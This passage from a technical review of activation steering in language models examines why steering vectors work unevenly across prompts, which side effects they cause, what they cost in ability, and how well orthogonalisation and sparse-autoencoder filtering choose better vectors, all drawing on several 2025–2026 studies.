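The proof has a gap. It gets opposite outcomes by making the other concepts' combined sideways part either shorter or longer than the target's, but the two must be equally long if they cancel. The example still supports a weaker conclusion, that the two vectors alone aren't enough to tell which side the target concept is on. But the hypothesis assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, so someone who knew formality's direction could work out its sideways part for any prompt, and therefore the sector. On this reading, the outcome is unpredictable because nobody knows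 the concept's direction, not because prompts are inherently unpredictable.

### Shrinking the off-axis component

To test the hypothesis, Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B towards 100 concepts from AxBench, covering text, code and mathematics. They used two layers in each model and computed most vectors with DiffMean from 100 pairs. A larger language model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and its labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 answers.

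One experiment split the steering vector for each test prompt into a part along the prompt's ideal shift and an off-axis component, then multiplied the off-axis component by 1 − ρ. It tested 25 values of ρ from 0 to 1, each at 25 steering strengths. Shrinking the off-axis component delayed both the appearance of the concept and the breakdown of the text. The text was most stable with the component fully removed (ρ = 1). Qwen2.5-14B showed the same trade-off.

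Shrinking the off-axis component also shortens the vector, which could by itself delay both the concept's appearance and the breakdown. If the vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the axis, removing the off-axis component halves its length. The later breakdown may therefore be due only to the shorter length. The concept's later appearance is more informative about direction, because the procedure leaves the push along the axis unchanged. If that push alone produced the concept, ρ wouldn't affect when it appeared.

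On average, the off-axis component strengthens the target effect, but it also lowers the steering strength at which the text breaks down, which narrows the usable range. It is unclear whether keeping the component is worse overall, because the concept also appears at a lower steering strength. Comparing vectors of equal length would help to settle this.

Much of this component may come from variation between prompts rather than estimation error. An ideal shift for one prompt includes every difference between two particular answers, such as their wording and length. If these shifts scatter around their mean as widely as the pair differences that Braun measured for typical behaviours (r ≈ 31), the formula for sampling error, with N = 1, gives each shift a cosine of only about 0.18 with the mean. Even a perfectly estimated DiffMean vector would then have 97% of its squared length off a given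 prompt's axis. For the most steerable behaviours (r ≈ 3), the figure would be 75%. At r = 31, going from 100 pairs to an unlimited number raises the DiffMean vector's expected cosine with a new prompt's ideal shift only from 0.15 to 0.18.

Averaging over many pairs removes the peculiarities of individual answers, so DiffMean may estimate the concept better than the shift for one prompt does. Part of what the test treats as deviation from the ideal would then be the concept itself, which would explain why the off-axis component promotes the concept. If the best shift does differ between prompts, however, no fixed vector can match it for every prompt. *IDEEA* (2026) therefore chooses a vector for each input, and *Where to Steer* (2026) chooses the layer.

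Removing the off-axis component also poses a practical problem. Computing a prompt's axis requires activations from a run in which the model already expresses the concept. Gao and colleagues obtained these by adding an instruction to the prompt, but if an instruction can make the model express the concept, steering may be unnecessary.

### Similar shifts, different outcomes

Similarity between ideal shifts evidently does not predict whether a steering vector will work on a new prompt. If the ideal shift determined the sector, two prompts with similar shifts should respond similarly to the same vector. For pairs of prompts for the same concept, Gao and colleagues correlated the cosine between the two ideal shifts with the difference between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034 in Gemma-2B and 0.019 at one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, and neither was statistically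 significant.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations. Suppose the log-odds of the concept appearing are b + αs, where b depends on the prompt, α is the steering strength, and s is the effect of one unit of strength. With s = 1, a prompt with b = −2 reaches even odds at α = 2, and a prompt with b = −6 does so at α = 6. Both prompts respond identically to steering, and their ideal shifts may point in the same direction, but they start at different distances from even odds. Noise in the individual shifts would weaken the correlation further.

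Gao and colleagues also test whether the axis determines the normal plane, using the formula

steerability ∝ |v_d|^(m+n) × sin^m θ × cos^n θ

They vary the total exponent m + n, choose the best split between m and n for each total, and record the correlation with measured steerability across concepts. The correlation rises to a single peak, which they take as support. I give this test little weight. The formula is largest where tan² θ = m/n, so choosing the right exponents can put the maximum at any angle between 0° and 90°, and they fit the exponents to the same data they use for the test. The formula also gives a steerability of zero at θ = 0, although the hypothesis starts from the premise that a push exactly along the axis is ideal.

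### Looking for the cylinder directly

Gao and colleagues also tried to map the cylinder around individual prompts. They used a method that Dunefsky and Cohan introduced in 2025 for training a steering vector on a single example. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model gives a high probability to a chosen text and a low one to its original answer:

loss = −Σ log P(target token) − Σ log(1 − P(original token))

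For each prompt, they trained 20 such vectors with maximum lengths from 0.1 to 2 times that of the ideal shift. They took the first principal component of the 20 vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. Across 2,451 cylinders in Gemma-2B, these three directions held 95% of the variance on average. This high share is unsurprising because every vector started as a multiple of the same ideal shift, so a single direction held all the variance before training. The plane reflects how training moved the vectors off that line, and nothing in the procedure ties it to overlapping concepts.

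They then steered with vectors at many positions along the axis and in 30 directions around it. In the examples they show, the low-loss and high-loss sides of the plane stayed in roughly the same places as the push along the axis grew, and the concept appeared sooner on the low-loss side. As a control, they repeated the measurements with a random axis and a random plane:

| Range of the average loss | Trained vectors | Random directions |
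|---|---|---|
| Along the axis | 6.05 | 1.59 |
| Around the axis | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The trained directions clearly matter more than random ones, but the direction around the axis made only about a twelfth as much difference as the position along it. Averaging may hide larger effects at particular strengths. The control changed the axis and the plane together, so it can't show whether this particular plane is special. Testing random planes around the trained axis would show that.

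Stable sectors are unsurprising. A small push v changes any smooth loss by about g · v, where g is the loss's gradient. This change is negative on one half of a plane and positive on the other, unless g is perpendicular to the plane. The measurements therefore show that some sideways directions help and others hurt, but they don't show why.

### What nonlinearity would predict

A rival explanation is that the model's response to steering is nonlinear, and that the curve bends at different strengths for different prompts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, and reports a mostly similar pattern in real language models. The probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls, and the best strength depends on the prompt. A fixed strength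 can therefore be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another.

They also prove that as α grows, the logits come to depend only on the steering vector, because αv outweighs everything that came from the prompt in the rescaling just before the logits. If this explanation is right, sectors should matter most at moderate strengths, and their effect should fade at high ones.

Two of Gao and colleagues' examples fit this prediction. In one, the concept appeared everywhere in the plane once the push along the axis was large enough. In the other, answers from the insensitive sector showed the concept at step 6 but had lost it by step 10. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports something similar across prompts. About a quarter of them resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logits, but the text often became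 incoherent or went off topic.

But breakdown at high strength can't explain all the variation. Tan and colleagues found negative slopes at strengths of 1.5 or less, on questions with single-token answers, where there is no long text to break down. Some prompts must therefore respond differently even to modest steering, as the cylindrical hypothesis predicts.

Nonlinearity better explains why the usable range ends. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the rest of the model handles an activation less reliably the further it moves from those that ordinary text produces. Their curves fit the measured loss of coherence well, mostly with R² above 0.95, but each has at least eight free parameters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Moving activations along the curved surface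 on which they naturally lie changed the output in a smooth, orderly way, while moving them in a straight line produced outputs far from natural ones.

If only distance matters, the off-axis component harms the text by making the push longer, and its direction should make no difference. A clean test would reverse the off-axis component while keeping its length and the push along the axis fixed. On the distance account, the text should break down at the same strength for both signs, while the cylindrical account implies that the concept should appear at a lower strength for one of them. Both accounts could be right, since the first concerns the high strengths where the text breaks down and the second concerns the lower strengths where the concept first appears.

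### When a small component does most of the damage

Distance alone can't determine the effect of an error, because models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations slightly and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, but it took less movement towards a single concept, such as gender or wealth, than towards a mixture of two to produce the same change. In their fitted formula, with an exponent of about 2.3, a push towards an equal mixture of two concepts must be about 5% larger to have the same effect as a push towards one of them, if the model is equally sensitive to both. This difference is probably too small to explain large differences between prompts. The formula also treats opposite directions alike, so it predicts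 matching sensitive regions on both sides of the axis rather than one helpful side and one harmful side.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They measured steering success by the probability of one suitable opening token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and found the 15 directions in which this measure curves most sharply as the steering vector changes. These directions held only 1–5% of a DiffMean vector's squared length. Removing them left a vector with a cosine of more than 0.97 with the original, yet it scored better on generated text in all 25 comparisons, across three models and three tasks. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

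With the original vectors, which were meant to increase refusals, Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests 36–44% of the time, compared with 78% without steering. With the edited vectors, it refused 88–98% of the time, so the edit did more than weaken the steering. The distance from natural activations barely changed, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference.

Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone and report that it reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. This is weaker evidence that the sharp part does harm than the improvement from removing it, because they count a reversal whenever the unwanted token is more likely than the wanted one, even if it was already more likely without steering. Random vectors produced such "reversals" on 60–86% of prompts in most conditions, and the sharp part's rate was no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36.

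This can be consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that the off-axis component promotes the concept. Gao and colleagues removed everything at right angles to a prompt's ideal shift, while Azizi and colleagues removed only 15 directions, chosen by their curvature. A vector's off-axis component can help on average even if a small part of it does a lot of damage.

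## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering a model to be more formal can also make its replies longer or less accurate, or make it less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A user who checks only for formality won't notice these changes, and two vectors that increase formality equally can differ in all of them.

### Equal target effects, unequal side effects

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the score for behaviour j, meaning the direction in activation space along which that score rises fastest. As before, a small push along v changes the score by about

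α (gⱼ · v)

Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 1)/√2, a side behaviour's gradient is (0, 1), and α = 1. The vectors (√2, 0) and (0, √2) both raise the target by 1, but the first leaves the side behaviour unchanged and the second raises it by about 1.41.

We can split the side behaviour's gradient into a multiple of the target's gradient g and a remainder q at right angles to it:

gⱼ = a g + q, so gⱼ · v = a (g · v) + q · v

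The overlap term, a (g · v), is the same for every vector with the same target effect. It arises because the two behaviours respond partly to the same direction in the model. The remainder term, q · v, depends on which of these vectors is used. In the example, the overlap term is 0.71 for both vectors, and the remainder term is −0.71 for (√2, 0) and +0.71 for (0, √2).

Random errors in v barely affect the remainder term. At the typical random cosine of 0.016, an error three times as long as the useful part of the vector adds only about 0.05 times the length of q. A systematic error can add far more. For example, if a formality vector also encodes text length, steering with it changes every behaviour that depends on text length.

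### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement of side effects so far. They studied 67 behaviours, such as empathy, minimal code changes and strictness in refusing, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they computed a DiffMean vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer.

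The experiment used 96 prompts from six settings, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because some behaviours appear only in response to certain kinds of prompt. For each of the 67 behaviours being steered, the model wrote four replies to every prompt at each of five steering strengths, all within a range where the text stayed coherent. This produced more than 128,000 replies per model. Another language model then scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

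The result is a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the slope of the measured score against steering strength, multiplied by the width of the strength range. Ong and colleagues kept only the rows where steering reliably changed the intended behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows in the three models.

Steering usually had side effects. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The median over all pairs is lower, since the method could not detect effects much below 0.1. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

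Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check was small, and random vectors hardly move any single score anyway, but it suggests that noise in the scoring is unlikely to explain the changes. A bigger concern is that people might not see the same changes. A second language model agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but when a human rated 15 of the behaviours, the ordering of the replies met the researchers' standard of agreement for only four.

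One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from terse, punchy replies to replies with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation. The matrix has only about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after random shuffling.

The scoring model might associate these traits with one another, or with long replies. Ong and colleagues tested both possibilities. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so the scores don't normally move together like this. Length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, and the pattern remained when they removed the scores' dependence on length.

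Ong and colleagues did not rule out a shared flaw in the vectors. Their 67 vectors may share a large component, as Kuli's vectors for three emotions do. Here the component would be elaboration, because prompts to show a behaviour may generally call for a fuller reply than prompts to hold back. Ong and colleagues subtracted the shared component when they compared vectors with one another, but not when they steered. If steering without it made the dominant pattern disappear, the vectors would be the cause.

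Even so, a shared component couldn't explain all of the effects. For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, the dominant pattern explains less than half of the effect's size, and 80% to 85% of the effects keep their sign when that pattern is removed.

### Why cosine similarity predicts side effects badly

Steering a model towards formality may also change its politeness. Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between vectors predicted such side effects poorly, explaining at most 19% of the variance on behaviours held out from the fit. The best of several corrected versions explained 23%, but which version was best differed between models. Steering could also change refusals even when the steering vector had a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector.

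Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar result with seven behaviours in four models, three of which Ong and colleagues had not studied. The rank correlation between cosine and side effect was 0.29, but only 0.04 when signs were ignored. Cosine therefore gave a little information about the direction of a side effect and almost none about its size.

Side effects are hard to predict from cosine similarity because it is symmetric and they are not. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half at random, both signs reappeared in each half for at least 95% of these opposite-sign pairs, so the reversals are not due to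 chance.

In the first-order calculation, steering toward one behaviour can raise a second, even when steering toward the second lowers the first. Suppose behaviour A has the gradient (1, 0) and the steering vector (1, 1), while B has the gradient (0, 1) and the steering vector (−1, 1). Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. A's vector also raises B by 1, but B's vector lowers A by 1. The cosine between the vectors is 0, so anyone using it to predict side effects would expect none.

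If every steering vector pointed along its own behaviour's gradient, reversals like this would not occur, because the effects in both directions would be positive multiples of g_A · g_B and so have the same sign. Multiplying all the gradients by one covariance matrix Σ, as in Haufe and colleagues' conversion from detecting to writing directions, would not produce reversals either, because g_AᵀΣg_B equals g_BᵀΣg_A. So in at least one direction of each reversed pair, the remainder term must outweigh the overlap term. This assumes a roughly linear response, which is consistent with the small amount of curvature Ong and colleagues found.

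### Forecasting side effects before steering

If we knew each behaviour's gradient, we could calculate the side effects of a new vector without running it. Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that effectively estimates these gradients from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model. They trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour, four to five layers after the steering layer, and a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steering layer. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j is

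(W vᵢ) · rⱼ = vᵢ · (Wᵀ rⱼ)

Here Wᵀrⱼ takes the place of the gradient gⱼ. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast treats the steered behaviour and the measured one differently, so it can predict effects of opposite sign when the two are swapped. It also works for measured behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, since these need only a probe.

For steered behaviours not used to fit the forecaster, its forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. For all 67, the forecaster's correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Given the measurement noise, a perfect forecast could have reached 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the ordering of side effects remains unexplained.

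The headline result is that, among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecaster was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. But plain cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, and in a matched comparison the forecaster led by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The forecaster's clearer advantages are better ranking and wider coverage.

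The forecaster is less useful for predicting the size of side effects. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had moved them was better at identifying the largest side effects, although this requires a matrix of measured effects. The behaviour being measured accounts for 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the behaviour being steered accounts for only 5% to 15%. Some behaviours evidently change under almost any steering, so they are worth checking whichever vector one uses.

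### How much ability does steering cost?

Steering can also make a model lose abilities unrelated to the target concept. Raj asked how far one can steer with DiffMean vectors before the loss of accuracy exceeds a fixed limit. The answer is a behaviour–capability frontier, which shows the largest behavioural gain available for each permitted loss of accuracy.

Raj studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj used validation questions to choose the layer for each behaviour. Raj then chose the strength between −2 and 2 on a grid that gave the largest gain while keeping accuracy within the budget on three protected tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The lower end of each test's 95% confidence interval had to stay within the budget. Finally, Raj tested the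 fixed vector, layer and strength on new questions.

The behavioural gains averaged 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Abilities were harder to preserve. When the allowed loss of ability was one percentage point, not steering was the best permitted choice for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. Only nine of the other 24 passed both the behavioural and the ability tests on new questions. With an allowed loss of three points, 40 of 55 passed both tests, and with five points, 43 of 56 did.

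Raj acknowledges that the success rate with a one-point budget is low partly because of the size of the tests. Suppose steering flips 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1500), or about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is already at −1 point. With a three-point budget, about 35% of the answers could flip before the lower end reached −3 points.

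Staying within the budget didn't protect other abilities. At the strengths chosen for the three-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, far more than the budget. Each condition used only 64 problems, so the drop was clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity 6.6% higher on average. This increase was greater when the push was larger relative to the activations (rank correlation 0.82). *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that steering can also weaken safety behaviour that the user never meant to change.

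Reversing the vector helps distinguish a specific side effect from general damage, because a first-order side effect changes sign with the steering strength and general damage does not. In Raj's tests of written replies, scored from 0 to 4, the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector pushed towards hallucination or away from it, which looks like general damage. The sycophancy score moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering.

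In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern on MMLU. Some weak pushes slightly improved a small Gemma model's score, and reversing the vectors removed the improvement or turned it into a loss, so those side effects must depend on direction.

### What the control vectors rule out

Any large push disturbs a model, so Raj compared the DiffMean vectors with three kinds of control at the chosen layers and strengths. For each of the 109 distinct settings, there were 20 control vectors of each kind:

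| Control | What it shares with the real vector | Share of settings where the real vector clearly won |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched random vector | Length | 96% |
| Label-shuffled vector | Length, contrast pairs and extraction method | 72% |
| KL-matched random vector | Amount of change in the output on unrelated prompts | 84% |

A clear win here means a target gain above the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls' gains, which is close to the largest of them. Raj also reports that the average gain for every kind of control was near zero, as expected, since a control vector and its opposite are equally likely and their effects cancel.

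KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show why matching it is a stricter control than matching length. For a small divergence κ, the target effect is approximately

√(2κ) × (g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output responds to a push in each direction. Fixing κ removes any advantage a vector gains merely by changing the output more. What remains is how efficiently it turns output change into the target behaviour, and on this measure DiffMean usually did well. But κ is a single number. Two vectors with the same κ can harm different abilities, and Raj reports only the target gains of the controls, not what they did to accuracy.

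The label-shuffled control, which should destroy the concept, has a different weakness. It swaps the two sides of each contrast pair at random, then rescales the resulting vector to the original length. Luo and colleagues found that this often leaves much of the direction intact. In Qwen3-14B, they compared a vector that steers against sycophancy with 320 shuffled versions. A quarter of these had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and one in 20 had one above 0.87. The four that affected the behaviour more than the real vector all had cosines above 0.80 with it.

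Swapping labels does shrink the component along the real direction, roughly as 1/√N for N pairs. But it shrinks the whole vector at the same rate, so rescaling undoes the change. The typical cosine is therefore about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real direction, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosine was 0.58. Using more pairs doesn't reduce it.

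If Raj's vectors behave similarly, the best of 20 shuffled versions will often be nearly identical to the real vector, so the lower figure of 72% is weak evidence against DiffMean. Together, the controls are good evidence that the target effect depends on the learned direction, but they don't show whether another estimate of that direction would have fewer side effects.

### Concise replies seem less expert

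Some side effects appear without any steering vector. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary prompts to ask three models for replies in 12 styles, such as concise, friendly or expert. A language model then compared each reply with one that the replying model had written without a style instruction.

When the prompt asked for a concise reply, the judge rated that reply more expert than the other in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in only 23.2%, where 50% would mean no effect. No vector was used, so poor extraction can't explain this. The model may have learned to associate brevity with a lack of expertise, or brief replies may have less room to show expertise. The judge may also mistake length for expertise.

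Cho and colleagues then tried to restore expertise in Llama 3, either by asking for both styles or by keeping the concise prompt and adding an expertise vector:

| Method | Judged more concise than the neutral reply | Judged more expert than the neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for concision | 81% | 28% |
| Prompt for concision and expertise | 48% | 71% |
| Prompt for concision, plus expertise vector | 37% | 66% |

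Both methods restored expertise but lost concision. The vector did slightly worse than the prompt on both counts, so it may have added some harm, but most of the conflict remains without the vector. Other pairs of styles don't conflict this way. Asking Qwen3 to be both polite and efficient made it seem more polite than asking for politeness alone.

Reversals also occur with prompts. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient, with a win rate of 66%, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert, with a win rate of 35%. The reversals in the cross-effect matrix show that the remainder term matters, but because prompts cause reversals too, they don't show that the vectors are badly estimated. The shift a prompt causes in the activations doesn't have to follow the behaviour's gradient either.

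### The vector or the concept?

To find out how much of a side effect comes from a poorly chosen direction and how much from concepts that the model ties together, one could run the following experiment:

1. Take one concept, one model and one layer, and compute several vectors from separate sets of contrast pairs, differently worded prompts and different extraction methods.
2. Tune the steering strength separately for each vector until all of them have the same effect on the target.
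3. Measure a full profile of side effects for each vector, and repeat the measurement with new replies to see how much of the variation is noise.
4. Measure the same profile for a prompt that has the same target effect.

If the vectors' side effects differ by more than the noise, the difference would come from the choice of vector. If all the vectors share a side effect that doesn't occur with the prompt, that would suggest it comes from adding a fixed vector, or from an error common to all the vectors. A side effect that also occurs with the prompt would probably reflect a link between the concepts, in the model or in the judge.

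Ong and colleagues have the full profile but only one vector per behaviour. An appendix explains how other extraction methods differ from DiffMean but doesn't test whether they lead to different side effects. Yang and colleagues come closer from the other side, with many methods and a narrower profile. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with the single-layer methods all acting at layer 20. They did not equalise the target effects, but some fixed vectors happened to have almost the same average gain. All the numbers below are changes on scales from 0 to 2, averaged over 50 concepts:

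| Model | Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Vector trained to reproduce texts | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | First principal component of activations | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | First principal component of differences | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
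| Gemma-2-9B | Vector trained to reproduce texts | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAE entry chosen for detecting the concept | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the smaller model, ReFT-r1 had nearly the same target effect as the vector trained to reproduce texts, but its losses in relevance and fluency were each about 40% smaller. Roughly that share of the text-trained vector's losses was therefore avoidable with another fixed vector. The prompt had a larger target effect than either vector, yet its relevance loss was only 20% of the text-trained vector's, and its fluency loss only 4%. Expressing the concepts therefore need not cause larger losses than the prompt did. The remaining 39% of the text-trained vector's relevance loss and 55% of its fluency loss could be due to the limits of fixed vectors or to the lack of a better one.

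These shares are rough because equal average gains can hide unequal gains on individual concepts, and relevance and fluency are weak measures of traits such as expertise or honesty. The ranking of methods also varies. In the larger model, ReFT-r1 had a gain of 1.24 and lost 0.91 in relevance, while HyperSteer, which generates its vectors with a separate network, had a gain of 1.25 and lost only 0.44.

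Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for general abilities in a wider comparison, which averaged the losses on 11 measures, including maths, knowledge, social bias and resistance to misuse. No steering method achieved a larger target effect than the prompt without also causing greater average losses. This held for almost any weighting of the 11 measures, and for about nine in ten weightings that concentrated on a few of them.

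Which of the two causes matters more probably depends on the side effect. Much of the loss of fluency and relevance seems avoidable, since a prompt can produce the same concept with far less loss. The loss of expertise in concise replies seems much more likely to come from a link between the concepts, since prompts cause it too. For most side effects in the cross-effect matrix, nobody has yet compared steering with prompting.

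Ong and colleagues' method takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 replies to profile one vector. Profiling five vectors for each of ten behaviours would therefore take 96,000 replies, fewer than they generated for a single model.

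## Can a better single vector be chosen?

Two fixed vectors with the same target effect can differ by about 40% in how much they reduce fluency and relevance, so the choice matters. Fixing the target effect leaves 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions free, and also keeping 20 other behaviours the same leaves 4,075. To choose one vector, the user needs a rule for ranking the remaining candidates, such as preferring the shortest.

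A rule of this kind always returns a vector, but that vector may still be arbitrary. The rule determines the direction only if people who apply it with different examples, dictionaries and random seeds get nearly the same vector. Otherwise, the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of examples, dictionary or seed. The rule can still be useful if every vector it might return steers well.

### Subtracting protected concepts

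The simplest rule is orthogonalisation, which subtracts the directions of concepts the user wants to protect. If v is a formality vector and p is a vector of length 1 for politeness, the edited vector is

v′ = v − (v · p) p

which is at right angles to p. This protects politeness only if p points along the gradient of the politeness score, because the side effect is the dot product of v′ with that gradient. Subtracting politeness's own steering vector may not help. In the earlier example of behaviours A and B, the two steering vectors are already perpendicular, so there is nothing to subtract, yet A's vector raises B by 1. Subtracting B's gradient, (0, 1), from A's vector, (1, 1), leaves (1, 0), which raises A by 1 and doesn't affect B.

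Even the right subtraction greatly weakens the target effect when two behaviours respond to similar directions. If their gradients have a cosine of 0.9, a vector along the target's gradient keeps only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its target effect after the subtraction. Restoring the full effect takes a push 2.3 times as long as the original, which brings all the risks of a long push.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested orthogonalisation on vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared the original vectors with five edited sets, ranging from mild reductions in overlap to full perpendicularity. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies for each trait from 1 to 5, and the effect of a vector is the difference between replies steered up and replies steered down. Averaging their results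 over the five traits gives:

| Model | Vectors | Effect on target trait | Largest effect on another trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Large overlaps halved | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fully perpendicular | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral-8B | Large overlaps halved | 2.54 | 2.50 |
| Ministral-8B | Fully perpendicular | 2.34 | 2.24 |

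Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in one model and 15% in the other. We would expect this if the steering vectors differ from the gradients. The traits may also be linked in the model or in the judge's idea of personality, in which case no choice of vector would separate them. Finally, the steering may have been too strong for the test to show an improvement, since the difference between two ratings can't exceed 4 on this scale and many of the side effects were already around 3.

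Fluency also fell. For openness in Llama, it dropped from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering down, although the baseline figures come from the group's earlier paper. That paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), reports that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, whereas the target effects in the table barely changed. The results may differ because researchers vary in whether they scale the shortened vectors back up.

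The subtraction procedure also involves arbitrary choices. If two vectors are 60° apart, the Gram–Schmidt method, which works through a list in order, leaves the first unchanged and turns the second by 30°. Löwdin's symmetric method, which Bhandari and colleagues used for the fully perpendicular set, turns each by 15°. Its result doesn't depend on the order of the traits, but it still depends on which traits are included, since adding a sixth that overlaps with the others would change all five vectors.

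Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, replace the subtraction with training. After training a probe for one trait, they train the next on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations shifted by random amounts of the first probe's vector. The shifts carry no information about the second trait, so training discourages the second probe from responding to them. In Llama-3-8B, steering with these probes gave higher trait scores than steering with independently trained probes at the same perplexity. The vectors still depend on the order of training, and steering with a probe that doesn't respond to the first trait's vector may still change the first trait.

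### Filtering out noise with a sparse autoencoder

An SAE allows finer edits, because its dictionary has thousands of entries. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use one to remove irrelevant parts of a vector:

1. Run the SAE on the activations for both sides of the contrast pairs.
2. For each entry j, compute Δⱼ, the difference between its average values on the two sides.
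3. Keep the k entries with the largest absolute differences and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations, add back the part that the full SAE had failed to reconstruct, and compute DiffMean or a probe as usual.

For DiffMean, we can simplify this. If wⱼ is the direction of entry j, the filtered vector is

v′ = v − Σ Δⱼ wⱼ, summed over the entries that were not kept

The method therefore removes the entries that differ least between the two sides. This should reduce sampling error, which adds a small difference to many entries, but it can't remove a strong confound. If the formal texts are much longer than the informal ones, the entries for length differ a lot, so the method keeps them.

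The test covered six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 prompts each. The success rate is the increase in the share of replies that show the behaviour. These are the averages over the six behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAE has 131,072 entries:

| Vector | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
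| Probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

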